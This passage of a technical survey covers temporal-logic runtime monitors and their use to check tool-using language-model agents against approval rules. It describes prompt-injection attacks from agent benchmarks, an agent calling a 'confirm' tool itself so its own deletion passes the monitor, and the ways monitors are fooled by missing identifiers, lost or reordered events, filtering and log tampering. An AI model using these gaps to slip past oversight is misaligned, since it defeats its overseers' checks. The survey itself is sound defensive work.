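The other way uses *binary decision diagrams* (BDDs), which Havelund and Peled apply to first-order monitoring in *Runtime verification*. A BDD represents a set of numbers as a chart of yes-or-no tests on their binary digits. To check whether a number is in the set, the monitor starts at the top, tests one digit at a time and follows the branch for 0 or 1 until it reaches "in" or "out". The diagram merges identical parts and leaves out tests that don't affect the result. The set of even numbers below 1,024 needs only one test, of the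 last digit, while a table would have 512 rows. A set without a regular pattern needs a much larger diagram.

The monitor DejaVu numbers data values as they occur and stores sets of them as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). Swapping the "in" and "out" leaves of the diagram for revoke(r) gives the diagram for ¬revoke(r), which is no larger. DejaVu reserves one number for all values that have not occurred yet, so the set for ¬revoke(r) includes them too.

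Unlike MonPoly, DejaVu accepts only past-time operators, needs an extension for time limits, and reports the step at which a violation happened but not the data values involved. According to Basin and colleagues, neither tool is faster in general. MonPoly is more convenient for the deletion rule, because its restriction causes no difficulty there and its output identifies the record. DejaVu suits a past-time rule whose negations MonPoly rejects.

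### Time limits on future events

The publication rule refers to the six days after a report appears, so the monitor cannot report a violation before those days have passed. MonPoly rejects formulas that use "eventually" without a time limit, because it might have to wait forever to evaluate them.

The delay can be longer than the limit, because the monitor tracks time only through the timestamps it reads. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider, Basin and colleagues) gives an example in which every event of one kind needs a matching event one or two time units later. Two such events, for d and e, happen at time 1. The match for d arrives at time 2, but no match for e arrives by its deadline, time 3. The monitor reports the violation at time 5, when it receives the next event, the late match for e.

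By default, MonPoly adds a final step with the largest possible timestamp to the end of a log, so that every deadline passes. If a report is published an hour before the log ends and no approval follows in that hour, MonPoly therefore counts it as a violation. Like finite-trace LTL, this default suits only complete logs, so an auditor checking yesterday's log from a system that is still running should turn it off.

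MonPoly and its relatives wait for the whole period even if an early event settles the matter. Suppose the agent must not export a record within two hours after deleting it. One way to search for violations is

```
delete(r) AND EVENTUALLY[0,2h] export(r)
```

If the agent exports the record five minutes after the deletion, the violation is already certain, but the monitor reports it only after the two hours are over. The past form reports it at the export:

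```
export(r) AND ONCE[0,2h] delete(r)
```

The past form is clearly better here, and essential if the monitor must block the export, but it may not always be available. Roşu proved that every safety rule can be stated in terms of the past, but this does not guarantee that a given language has a formula for it. In the full report on their 2008 work, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues noted that nobody knew whether the past operators of MFOTL alone can express everything that past and time-limited future operators can express together.

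### Time limits without data values

Simpler logics are enough for rules that need clock times but no data. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Monitoring of real-time properties* extends their three-valued monitors to *timed LTL*, which adds to LTL one operator for the time since the last event of a given kind and another for the time until the next. The deletion rule, if it doesn't treat records separately, can be written in timed LTL by adding a third condition to the earlier future form: at every deletion, at most 24 hours have passed since the last approval. Rules about real-valued signals, such as speed, need a different logic.

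Bauer and colleagues use monitors that are *event-clock automata*, in which a transition may depend on the time since an event last occurred or the time until it next occurs, as well as on the current event. The monitor can easily track the time since the last approval, for example, but the time until the next one is unknown, so it stores the prediction as a constraint and checks it as events arrive. As in the untimed case, the monitor gives its verdict at the earliest possible event. When Bauer and colleagues published this construction, they had implemented only the untimed version.

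Leaving out data values also allows monitors whose memory use hardly depends on the *event rate*, the number of events per unit of time. Basin, Bhatt and Traytel developed the first of these. Suppose every request must get a response within a minute. At 10,000 requests a second, a simple monitor has to track up to 600,000 undecided steps. But if requests carry no data, any response answers all of them, so requests from the same second with no response in between must get the same verdict. The monitor can report that their verdicts are equal and keep only one of the requests, which leaves about 60 undecided steps. It also has to count positions in the trace, and the count has more digits at a higher event rate, so Basin, Bhatt and Traytel call their monitors "almost" event-rate independent.

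This merging fails once requests carry data, because request 17 may get a response while request 18 does not. In 2017, Basin and colleagues left open whether the idea could be extended to rules with data. For the deletion rule, any extension would have to track which records have approval.

### Measured speed and memory

Basin and colleagues compared VeriMon+ with MonPoly and with two monitors for rules without data, Aerial and Hydra. Aerial uses the event-rate-independent method. The random logs covered 60 time units each, so at 1,000 events per unit a log had 60,000 events. The table gives running time and memory for three of their formulas:

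- *Linked events* finds events that share a value with one event in the last 10 time units and another in the next 10.
- *Most frequent value* finds the value that has occurred most often so far.
- *Alternation* checks whether two kinds of event took turns over the last 10 time units.

| Formula | Events per time unit | MonPoly | VeriMon+ | Aerial | Hydra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked events | 50 | under 0.1 s, 6 MB | 0.1 s, 9 MB | | |
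| | 1,000 | 38.0 s, 13 MB | 2.5 s, 22 MB | | |
| | 4,000 | over 60 s | 15.0 s, 65 MB | | |
| Most frequent value | 50 | 0.2 s, 9 MB | 6.0 s, 10 MB | | |
| | 1,000 | 10.9 s, 22 MB | over 60 s | | |
| | 4,000 | 50.8 s, 62 MB | over 60 s | | |
| Alternation | 50 | | 2.1 s, 8.6 MB | 0.3 s, 5.8 MB | 0.2 s, 3.2 MB |
| | 1,000 | | 34.1 s, 8.8 MB | 1.7 s, 6.4 MB | 0.3 s, 3.1 MB |
| | 4,000 | | over 60 s | 5.0 s, 6.5 MB | 0.6 s, 3.3 MB |

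The absolute times depend on the computer, but the differences between the tools are large. An 80-fold increase in the event rate raised Aerial's memory use by about an eighth. On the linked events, VeriMon+ was 15 times as fast as MonPoly at 1,000 events per unit, though it used more memory. MonPoly joins two tables at a time, and if a value is common, the first join can produce a huge number of rows that the join with the third table then eliminates. VeriMon+ joins all the tables at once and builds the result column by column, which keeps the intermediate tables small. The researchers made some values very common in these logs to highlight the difference, which would be smaller in a log with mostly distinct values.

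The result for the most frequent value is the opposite, by a wide margin. A team choosing between these tools should time them on its own rule and log.

### A monitor with a machine-checked proof

Monitors for MFOTL are complicated programs, and a fault in one can hide a violation. Schneider and colleagues therefore wrote the monitor VeriMon, the predecessor of VeriMon+, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a human-written proof. Their definitions and proofs take about 3,000 lines.

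The proof uses an *invariant*, a precise description of what the monitor's tables must contain after any given log. The researchers prove that the initial tables satisfy it and that every update preserves it. Therefore, for every formula VeriMon accepts and every log whose timestamps never decrease, each reported result is correct under the definition of MFOTL. VeriMon also eventually reports every certain result, provided time keeps advancing. The theorem does not guarantee the earliest possible report, so a monitor can satisfy it and still report a violation two hours after it became certain.

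Isabelle translates the proved algorithm into about 2,800 lines of OCaml code. The proof does not cover the code that reads formulas and logs, which comes from MonPoly, or the roughly 130 lines that connect that code to the algorithm. Users also have to trust Isabelle's translation, the OCaml compiler and the computer. The proof also does not show that the formula expresses what its author meant or that the log is accurate.

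VeriMon's proof originally came with a considerable loss of speed. On a formula with past and future operators, VeriMon processed roughly 4,000 events per second and MonPoly 23,000, though the paper does not name the hardware. VeriMon+ closed much of this gap for some formulas, as its results on linked events show, and its faster algorithms also have machine-checked proofs.

A slow but reliable monitor is also useful for testing fast ones. Schneider and colleagues generated thousands of random formulas and short random logs, ran VeriMon and MonPoly on them and compared the output. They found two faults in MonPoly:

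- After the last step of a log, it could report an additional violation at a step that did not exist.
- It gave wrong results for some formulas of the form "p and not (q since p)" if p's variables appeared in a different order the second time. The fault was in a heavily optimised part of the code.

The deletion rule has almost the same form as the second group. It does not have the fault because "delete" and "approve" are different events, but few users would guess that this matters.

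The comparison showed that some formulas have a different meaning in DejaVu than under the standard definition. If a variable appears in an equation, DejaVu considers only values that have already occurred in the log, a restriction its developers had documented. For example, the rule that record 24 must be on a protected list can be written as "there is no x such that x = 24 and x is not protected". If record 24 never appears in the log, DejaVu finds no such x and reports no violation, although the rule is violated under the standard definition.

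Later tests with VeriMon+ found more faults in MonPoly. In one, MonPoly did not correctly discard values that had become too old when it computed the minimum or maximum over a past period that excludes the present. All these faults were in a mature tool that had come second in the offline track of the first runtime-verification competition in 2014, so it makes sense to check an important rule by running two independent monitors on the same log. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compared MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu in this way on recorded attacks against language-model agents, using rules without time limits. All three flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks.

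*Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2026) contains the complete proof, so anyone with Isabelle can recheck it.

### Larger logs and richer rules

One monitor may be too slow for a very large log, but for some rules, a program can split the log among many monitors running in parallel. The deletion rule relates only events about the same record, so the program can send all events about one record to the same monitor. In a case study with Google, MonPoly's developers split a log of over 26 billion events from two years (0.4 terabytes) and monitored the parts separately. Splitting by record would not work for a limit on the total number of deletions per hour, because each monitor would receive only some of the deletions.

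In a live system, the best split changes over time, for instance when one user suddenly becomes very active. The monitors then have to exchange parts of their tables while they run, and a mistake in the exchange could lose an approval. Schneider and colleagues extended VeriMon's proof to such a design and considered the existing proof crucial for trusting the design.

Rules can also change while a monitor is running. For example, if an organisation extends the life of an approval from 24 to 48 hours, the monitor will already have discarded every approval older than 24 hours. It would then report false violations for up to a day unless someone restored the missing entries from the log. Changing a running monitor's rule is still a research topic, which *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) addresses.

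MonPoly's events carry only strings and numbers, but a tool call may contain lists and nested fields. In *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types*, Lima Graf, Krstić and Schneider add types for such data to MFOTL, along with a small programming language for working with them.

MFOTL also lacks recursive definitions, which would be a natural way to follow a secret through any number of copies. For example, a file could be defined as sensitive if it was sensitive at the start or if someone copied it from a sensitive file. An extension of VeriMon allows recursive definitions if they refer only to earlier steps. *SoK* (2026), a survey of temporal reasoning in intrusion detection, relies on this extension for two of its attack patterns. The survey leaves open whether realistic attack patterns need recursion and whether monitors could handle it efficiently enough.

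Explanations of verdicts may be the most useful recent addition for a person who has to act on a violation. Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2024), in *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, describe a monitor that justifies each verdict with a *proof tree*, which breaks the verdict down into facts about individual events. For the deletion of B at step 4, the tree would contain the facts that the agent deleted B at that step and that neither step 3 nor step 4, the only steps in the preceding 24 hours, was an approval of B. A separate program checks the tree, and the researchers proved that program correct in Isabelle. The monitor can then be fast without being proved correct itself, because the checker would reject an explanation that did not support the verdict.

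## Recording a log that supports the verdict

Even a monitor with a machine-checked correctness proof reports a legitimate deletion as a violation if the approval is missing from the log. For the deletion rule, the log must contain every approval, revocation and deletion in order, along with the record each one concerns. If approvals expire, it must also contain the time of each event.

### From activity to propositions

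*Instrumentation* is the code or hardware that makes a system emit the events a monitor reads. In a Java program, a tool can add a short call before or after every operation that a rule mentions. *Faster Explicit-Trace Monitoring-Oriented Programming for Runtime Verification of Software Tests* (Guan, d'Amorim and Legunsen, 2025) describes a rule for programs that write data through a stream into a buffer. The program must flush or close the stream before reading the buffer, or it may get incomplete data. The added calls emit an event when the program creates the stream, writes to it, flushes it, closes it or reads the buffer. Each event identifies its stream or buffer, so the monitor can follow many of them at once.

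An agent's tool calls are often logged already, but it is easy to make mistakes when mapping them to "delete" and "approve". Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through monitors and mapped the calls by looking for keywords in the tools' names. Their first list of approval keywords included "ack" (for "acknowledge"), which also occurs in "slack". As a result, 595 calls to tools that add people to Slack or remove them counted as approvals, and each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. Some tools that only look up transactions also counted as payments. Correcting these errors raised the share of successful attacks that the monitor flagged from 61.6% to 70.1%, and lowered the share of harmless runs it flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

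The corrected keywords still agreed with hand-made labels for only 47 of 54 tools. The same formulas flagged between 69.0% and 79.9% of successful attacks, and between 26.0% and 43.9% of harmless runs, depending on which of four mappings from tools to kinds of action the researchers used. An organisation that monitors its own agent can avoid this guesswork by listing what each of its tools does.

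A tool's name doesn't show who acted, either. In one recorded attack, the agent calls "search_db", "read", "confirm_for_deletion" and "delete". The third name contains "confirm", so it counts as an approval and the monitor accepts the deletion. But the agent made that call itself, and the name doesn't show that a person confirmed anything. Ferrando (2026) warns in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's claim that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. In Ferrando's example of an agent that responds to security incidents, ordinary application code validates each approval and passes the monitor a yes-or-no value that the model cannot set.

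The mapping also has to distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. In Ferrando's example, "approval" becomes true only when the approval step completes, because a request for approval can fail. A risky action counts as soon as the agent attempts it, so that the monitor can check it before it takes effect. An auditor who wants to know which records the agent deleted needs completed deletions instead.

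### Histories that look alike

Ferrando gives a precise condition for when a log contains enough information. If two possible histories look the same to the monitor, they must have the same correct answer:

**for all histories τ and τ′ in H, if obs(τ) = obs(τ′), then b(τ) = b(τ′)**

H is the set of histories that can occur in the deployment, obs(τ) is what the monitor receives from history τ, and b(τ) is the correct answer at that point. Ferrando proves that the correct answer can always be derived from the monitor's observations exactly when any two histories in H with the same obs value also have the same b value. If two histories produce the same observations but have different correct answers, any answer is wrong for at least one of them. Conversely, if the condition holds, all histories that produce the same observations share one correct answer, so the observations determine it. The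 proof does not provide a way to compute that answer.

The condition fails for the deletion rule if the log records approvals without a record identifier:

| What happened | What the log contains | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| approve(A), delete(A) | approve, delete(A) | complies |
| approve(B), delete(A) | approve, delete(A) | violation |

No formula or monitor can distinguish these two histories using this log. Accepting both misses a violation, and rejecting both raises a false alarm.

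The same log is sufficient for a rule that only requires some earlier approval, because both histories then comply. It is also sufficient if each session concerns a single record and has its own monitor, because the second history then cannot occur. The condition also allows an organisation to leave sensitive data out of the monitor's input. For example, the monitor does not need the approver's password if a trusted program has checked it and passes on the result and the record's identifier.

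Ferrando tested the failure on an agent that may send a report about an incident only after an approval for that incident. The approvals happened inside LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and the agent sent reports through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools. A second monitor checked each report's destination and text. Six of the eight requests to send a report were unsafe.

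| What the approval monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Events from both sources, with incident identifiers | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the identifiers | 1 | 0 |
| Only the MCP events, with identifiers | 0 | 2 |

Without identifiers, an approval for incident A also permitted a report about incident B. With MCP events alone, the monitor never received an approval, so it blocked both legitimate reports. Ferrando constructed these cases to illustrate the condition, so the counts do not show how often such errors happen in practice.

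### Lost, reordered and misdated events

The effect of losing an event depends on which one it is. In the seven-event log from the first section (approve, read, delete, revoke, delete, approve, delete), losing one event has these effects:

| Lost event | Effect |
|---|---|
| approve, at step 1 or 6 | false alarm at the next deletion |
| revoke, at step 4 | missed violation at step 5 |
| delete, at step 5 | missed violation |
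| read, or a permitted deletion | none |

A lost revocation is therefore more dangerous than a lost approval, since a missed violation goes unnoticed.

Numbering the entries reveals many losses, because a lost entry leaves a gap. Ferrando's tool, AgenticRV, numbers events as they arrive, and if it fails to deliver one to a monitor, it marks that monitor as out of sync. A monitor for the deletion rule should then treat the approval as unknown until the next approval or revocation, as it would after a late start. But numbering cannot reveal events that the instrumentation never emitted, such as deletions made directly in the database. To detect such deletions, an auditor can compare the number of records that have disappeared with the number of deletions in the log.

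Events can arrive in the wrong order if different programs record them. In the seven-event log, swapping two neighbouring events changes the monitor's output for four of the six possible pairs. For instance, if an approval service is slow to send the revocation at step 4, the deletion at step 5 reaches the monitor first and looks legitimate.

AgenticRV's monitors process events in the order they are delivered, whatever their timestamps. Sorting by timestamp would help only if the clocks were accurate enough. If two clocks differ by five seconds, sorting can place a revocation after a deletion that actually happened two seconds later. It is safer to have one component, such as the database, put approvals, revocations and deletions in order as it processes them.

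Clock errors can also make the verdict wrong for a rule with a time limit, even when the log has the events in the right order. Suppose approvals expire after 24 hours and the approval service's clock is an hour fast. If a deletion happens 24.5 hours after an approval, the log will show a gap of 23.5 hours, and the monitor will wrongly accept the deletion. If the organisation knows that its clocks never differ by more than five minutes, an auditor can accept approvals that appear to be up to 23 hours 55 minutes old, reject those that appear more than 24 hours 5 minutes old, and leave the rest undecided.

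Rounding timestamps down causes similar errors. If a log keeps only whole hours, an approval at 09:10 and a deletion at 09:50 the next day appear to be exactly 24 hours apart, so the deletion seems to comply with a limit of [0,24h] when it actually came 40 minutes late.

### Filtering out irrelevant events

Removing reads from the log does not change the verdict on the deletion rule, but it can change the verdict on a rule that counts steps. Suppose a deletion requires an approval within the last six steps, and the agent reads seven records between the approval and the deletion. The approval is eight steps old, so the deletion is a violation. If a filter removes the reads, the approval appears to be one step old and the monitor accepts the deletion. Ferrando therefore advises checking the sufficiency condition again after any change to a filter, even one made only to save time.

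The "previously" operator has the same problem. In the log "approve, read, delete", the formula "previously approve" is false at the deletion, but it becomes true if the read is removed.

Kekatos and colleagues also filtered out calls that were irrelevant to their rules. This was safe for rules that depend only on whether an approval has ever occurred, because the number of steps since the approval doesn't affect the verdict. For rules with time limits, they kept each event's actual time. Filtering can still delay the report of a missed deadline, because a monitor like MonPoly tracks time only through the events it receives.

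### What producing events costs

Researchers have measured the overhead of instrumentation most thoroughly for Java. JavaMOP is a widely used tool that instruments Java programs and monitors them against rules in LTL and several other notations. In *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, Guan and Legunsen (2024) used it to monitor the unit tests of 1,544 open-source projects against 160 rules for using Java's standard library correctly. On average, the tests took 23.6 times as long with monitoring. The median was 7.9 times, and in the worst case, tests that normally took 47 seconds ran for over a day. But in 40.9% of the projects, monitoring added less than 12.48 seconds, which earlier researchers had considered acceptable.

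Adding the instrumentation that produces the events took 60.5% of this time, while managing monitors and processing events took 15.5%. Running the projects' own code took 9.8%, and waiting for locks took 9.3%. Earlier research had concentrated on making the checking faster. For example, *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) reports that on one demanding program, JavaMOP always added more than 440% to the running time, while a newer tool that removed unneeded monitors added less than 260%.

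JavaMOP instruments each class when Java loads it, so every test run repeats the work, while a deployed service does it only at start-up. Guan and Legunsen also tried instrumenting the code in advance. The monitored tests then ran eight times as fast on average, not counting the time spent on instrumentation, but the method failed for 253 of 1,532 projects. Reinstrumenting only the code that had changed since a program's previous version made the method more practical. In the few projects with the highest overheads, checking took most of the time, so faster instrumentation would not help them much.

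Another option is to instrument less of the system. The tool in *Runtime Instrumentation for Reactive Components (Extended Version)* (2024) lets a developer choose which processes emit events. By Ferrando's condition, leaving a process out is safe only if the rule doesn't depend on its events.

Guan and Legunsen collected 3.4 billion traces during tests, and 99.87% repeated an earlier trace, with the same events at the same places in the code. A repeated trace cannot reveal a new bug that breaks these rules, so a testing tool can skip it. A monitor on a live system has to check repeated traces too, because a second unauthorised deletion destroys another record.

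JavaMOP discards each event after processing it. When it reports a violation, it gives only the code location of the last event, and a developer may need hours to reconstruct the earlier events. TraceMOP stores the traces so that developers can examine them, but Guan and colleagues found it up to 10.3 times slower than JavaMOP. They developed LazyMOP, which stores each distinct trace once and checks it just before the tests end. On 179 projects, LazyMOP was 1.9 times as fast as TraceMOP on average.

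A tool called Valg saves more time by learning which monitors are likely to be redundant and not creating them. Kim, Dutta and Legunsen (2025) report in *Faster Runtime Verification during Testing via Feedback-Guided Selective Monitoring* that Valg was up to 20.2 times faster than JavaMOP and found 99.6% of the violations. With its default settings, however, it checked only 76.7% of the distinct traces. That may be a good tradeoff in testing, but a monitor meant to prevent deletions should not skip any traces.

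Monitoring adds little computing time to an agent. In Ferrando's test, a trivial LangGraph workflow took 0.22 milliseconds on its own. Instrumentation added 0.70 milliseconds and the first monitor another 0.41. These increases are large relative to the workflow's own running time, but a single call to a language model usually takes hundreds of times longer. The test monitors returned an answer immediately, so the figures don't include the time needed to evaluate a real rule.

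Storing and processing the logs may cost more. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories to argue that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical. They say companies should log less detail and monitor the riskiest deployments most closely. They also note that network security teams cut costs by sampling, for instance logging one packet in a thousand. Sampling individual events would make a log useless for checking the deletion rule, because it would lose most of the approvals and revocations. Dropping all the reads would save space and keep those events.

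### Replaying recorded attacks on agents

Kekatos and colleagues examined how much temporal monitors can detect in agent logs that already exist. They did not need to run any agents, because three public benchmarks include recordings:

- **AgentDojo** tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other content that the agent reads. Its tasks involve banking, travel, Slack and office work.
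- **STAC** contains 483 attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one.
- **R-Judge** contains 571 records of agent behaviour, each with a label of safe or unsafe.

The researchers wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of action: destroying something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending information out, or changing a device or configuration.

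| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | no harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo runs come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with no defence against prompt injection. The harmful runs are the 1,931 successful attacks out of 6,680 attempts. Across recordings of 22 models, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs. The rules did much worse on R-Judge because most of its unsafe records involve harmful text, such as unsafe advice, which a rule about the order of actions can't detect.

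We can learn little about temporal logic from these results, because the logs contain almost no history for the rules to check. None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so "once approve" is always false and G(delete → once approve) has the same effect as G ¬delete. The other rules likewise become bans on a type of action. Only 6 STAC chains and 2 R-Judge records contain approval-like calls. None of the three benchmarks has real timestamps, so the rules could not require a recent approval. The researchers acknowledge that a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same results.

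A ban on a type of action works badly when the agent's job requires that action. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because users legitimately ask the agent to make payments. On the travel tasks, they flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7%. The researchers treat an early alarm as a chance to prevent the harm. But the rules fire on any action of a risky type, so legitimate steps in the user's own task may have triggered some of these early alarms.

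### Using the history that the logs do contain

The logs contain the names of many payees and recipients. Suppose an agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In a harmless run, the payee is a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In an attack, the payee's account number appears only in an email. Both runs make calls with the same names in the same order, so only the data returned by the earlier calls can distinguish them.

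Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that allows a transfer only to a payee who has already appeared in structured account data:

**G ∀p (transfer(p) → once known_payee(p))**

A similar rule allows emails only to people who have already appeared in structured contact data, such as an address book or calendar.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any financial action | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
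| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Office work: any export | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Office work: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

These samples of harmless runs are small, so the researchers also pooled runs from all the models. The payee rule removed alarms from 75 of 700 harmless banking runs, and the recipient rule removed them from 37 of 1,376 office runs. They report that both reductions are highly significant because no run gained an alarm. But no run could have gained one, since each new rule can fire only where the general one did. The sizes of the reductions, about 11 percentage points for banking and 3 for office work, are more informative.

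The improvement is also smaller when all the rules run together. With both refinements, the share of harmless runs flagged across all four groups of tasks fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because many of these runs also triggered other rules. The share of successful attacks flagged hardly changed, falling from 69.9% to 69.4%.

Untrusted content in a history can cause a monitor to reach a wrong verdict. Kekatos and colleagues removed the weakness they tested by trusting a value only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made.

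### Why the approvals were missing

In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start of each run and the agent then works alone. The user never has a chance to approve a proposed action, so better recording would not produce any approvals. STAC averages 2.61 user messages per run. A search of these messages found 39 chains in which the user clearly gave permission, but the permission came before the harmful step in only 3 of them.

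They compared this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail requests. Its policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. The 1,980 recorded runs average 7.08 user messages, and in 1,039 of them (52.5%), the user gives permission before the agent makes a change. On these logs, the approval rules could therefore do more than ban types of action. But τ-bench has no attacks, so they could not measure how many the rules would catch. A benchmark that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would be a much better test of temporal monitoring.

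None of the existing benchmarks the researchers examined could test rules with time limits, so they wrote their own logs for those rules. MonPoly correctly accepted an export 12 hours after the user's consent and rejected one after 48 hours. These tests confirm that the language can express such rules, but they don't show how well the rules would work on real agents.

### How many alarms would be real

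Successful attacks are probably much rarer in normal use than in a benchmark. Suppose an organisation's agents complete 100,000 runs, and 1% of these are successful attacks. If the five general rules perform as they did on the GPT-4o recordings, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 701 | 299 | 1,000 |
| Harmless runs | about 29,000 | about 70,000 | 99,000 |

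Only about 2.4% of the alarms are real, or one in 42. At five minutes each, checking them all would take nearly 2,500 hours. The 123 harmless runs are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the share flagged is 22.0% to 37.8%, but even at the lower end only about 3% of the alarms would be real.

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking actions. If 1% of runs are attacks, even review looks impractical. For half of the alarms to be real, the rules would have to flag no more than about 0.7% of harmless runs while still catching 70% of attacks. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the effect of too many false alarms in cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones.

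### A log format with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, all available when the agent calls a tool. The table shows how these fields could help with the deletion rule.

| Fields | Use |
|---|---|
| tool, action, object | identify a deletion and the record concerned |
| approval_id | links the deletion to a particular approval |
| timestamp | shows whether the approval has expired |
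| actor, session_id | show who acted and in which session |
| source, trust_domain | help the monitor to judge whether it can rely on the data |
| state_before, state_after | show what the deletion changed |
| recipient | not needed here, but essential for payments and messages |

The benchmarks record the tool and action, and sometimes the object or recipient. None of them records an approval identifier, a session identifier, a real timestamp, the state before and after the action, or the trust domain.

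The format has no sequence number, so a missing entry may go unnoticed, and no explicit field to distinguish an attempted action from a completed one. The approval identifier shows which approval the agent relied on, but only a separate revocation event can show that the approval no longer applied. As AgentDojo illustrates, the identifier will be empty if the user never has a chance to approve anything.

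Srikumar and Nguyen also call for a common format for agent logs. They want it to include privacy protections from the start, covering what companies log, who can read the logs and how long companies keep them.

### Log integrity and the EU AI Act

An agent that can delete records should not be able to delete or edit the log of what it did. The simplest protection is to have a separate program write the log from an account the agent can't access. A *hash chain* makes later tampering easier to detect. Each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so changing or removing an entry breaks the link to the next one. Someone who can rewrite the entire log could recompute all the fingerprints, so the organisation should regularly copy the latest one to a system outside that person's control. A hash chain does not reveal entries that were false when written or events that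 were never logged.

These protections need not slow an agent down much. In Ferrando's measurements, writing a log entry took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and processing and fingerprinting 256 kilobytes of data took about three quarters of a millisecond. The first figure excludes the wait for confirmation that the entry is on disk. Without that wait, a power failure could erase the last few entries. If one of them was a revocation, a monitor that rebuilt its state from the log would accept deletions that it should reject.

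Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces, will soon require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after its release and during its use.

This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already regulates.

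The Act does not specify exactly which data to record. The compliance guide *Record-keeping* explains that this depends on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of human oversight. The deletion rule supports this argument, because checking it requires a record of when people gave and revoked their approval as well as a log of every tool call.

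## Blocking an action before it breaks the rule

To save the record that the agent deletes at step 5 of the example log, a checkpoint must hold the deletion call, check it with the monitor, and release it only if the monitor's verdict allows it. This takes little extra work for the deletion rule, because the monitor can read its stored bit as easily before the deletion as after it. Other rules are harder to enforce because they require an action that the system might never take, or because they become impossible to satisfy several steps before anything forbidden happens.

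### Stopping the run at the first forbidden step

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) introduced the *security automaton*, which reads each step a program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition for that step from its current state, the program takes the step and the automaton follows the transition. If it has none, the enforcement mechanism terminates the program. (This is the Schneider who defined liveness with Alpern, not the one who worked on VeriMon.) For the deletion rule, the automaton needs two states, *approved* and *not approved*, and only *approved* has a transition for a deletion. On the log "approve, read, delete, revoke, delete, approve, delete", the mechanism terminates the program just before the fifth event.

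Schneider proves that a mechanism of this kind can enforce only safety properties. It observes a single run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares runs, such as a ban on letting a secret influence a public value. It also cannot observe future steps. If a trace is unacceptable as it stands, the mechanism cannot let it through even if later events could repair it, because the program might stop before they occur. Finally, it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Together these conditions define a safety property.

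In one example, once a customer pays for a service, the only action the provider is allowed to take is to deliver it. A security automaton can block every other action, but it can't make the provider deliver, because a provider that stops acting breaks no rule the automaton can enforce.

Terminating the program cannot enforce some safety properties either. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program terminates, so someone already waiting can still exceed the limit. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, termination does enforce it, but also prevents any further printing.

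### Holding actions back and inserting new ones

A mechanism that blocks every deletion also enforces the deletion rule, so a useful definition of enforcement has to exclude needless blocking. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) require an enforcer to be *sound* and *transparent*. It is sound if the actions it lets through always comply with the rule, and transparent if it leaves a run that already complies essentially unchanged.

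They then study *edit automata*, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf. On the example log, an edit automaton can drop the fifth event and let the run continue, so the approved deletion at step 7 still happens. With Schneider's automaton, that deletion never happens. His automaton still counts as transparent, because transparency only requires a monitor to preserve runs that comply from beginning to end.

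Edit automata can also enforce rules that are not safety properties. Suppose every deletion must eventually be followed by a receipt, and one receipt covers all earlier deletions:

**G(delete → F receipt)**

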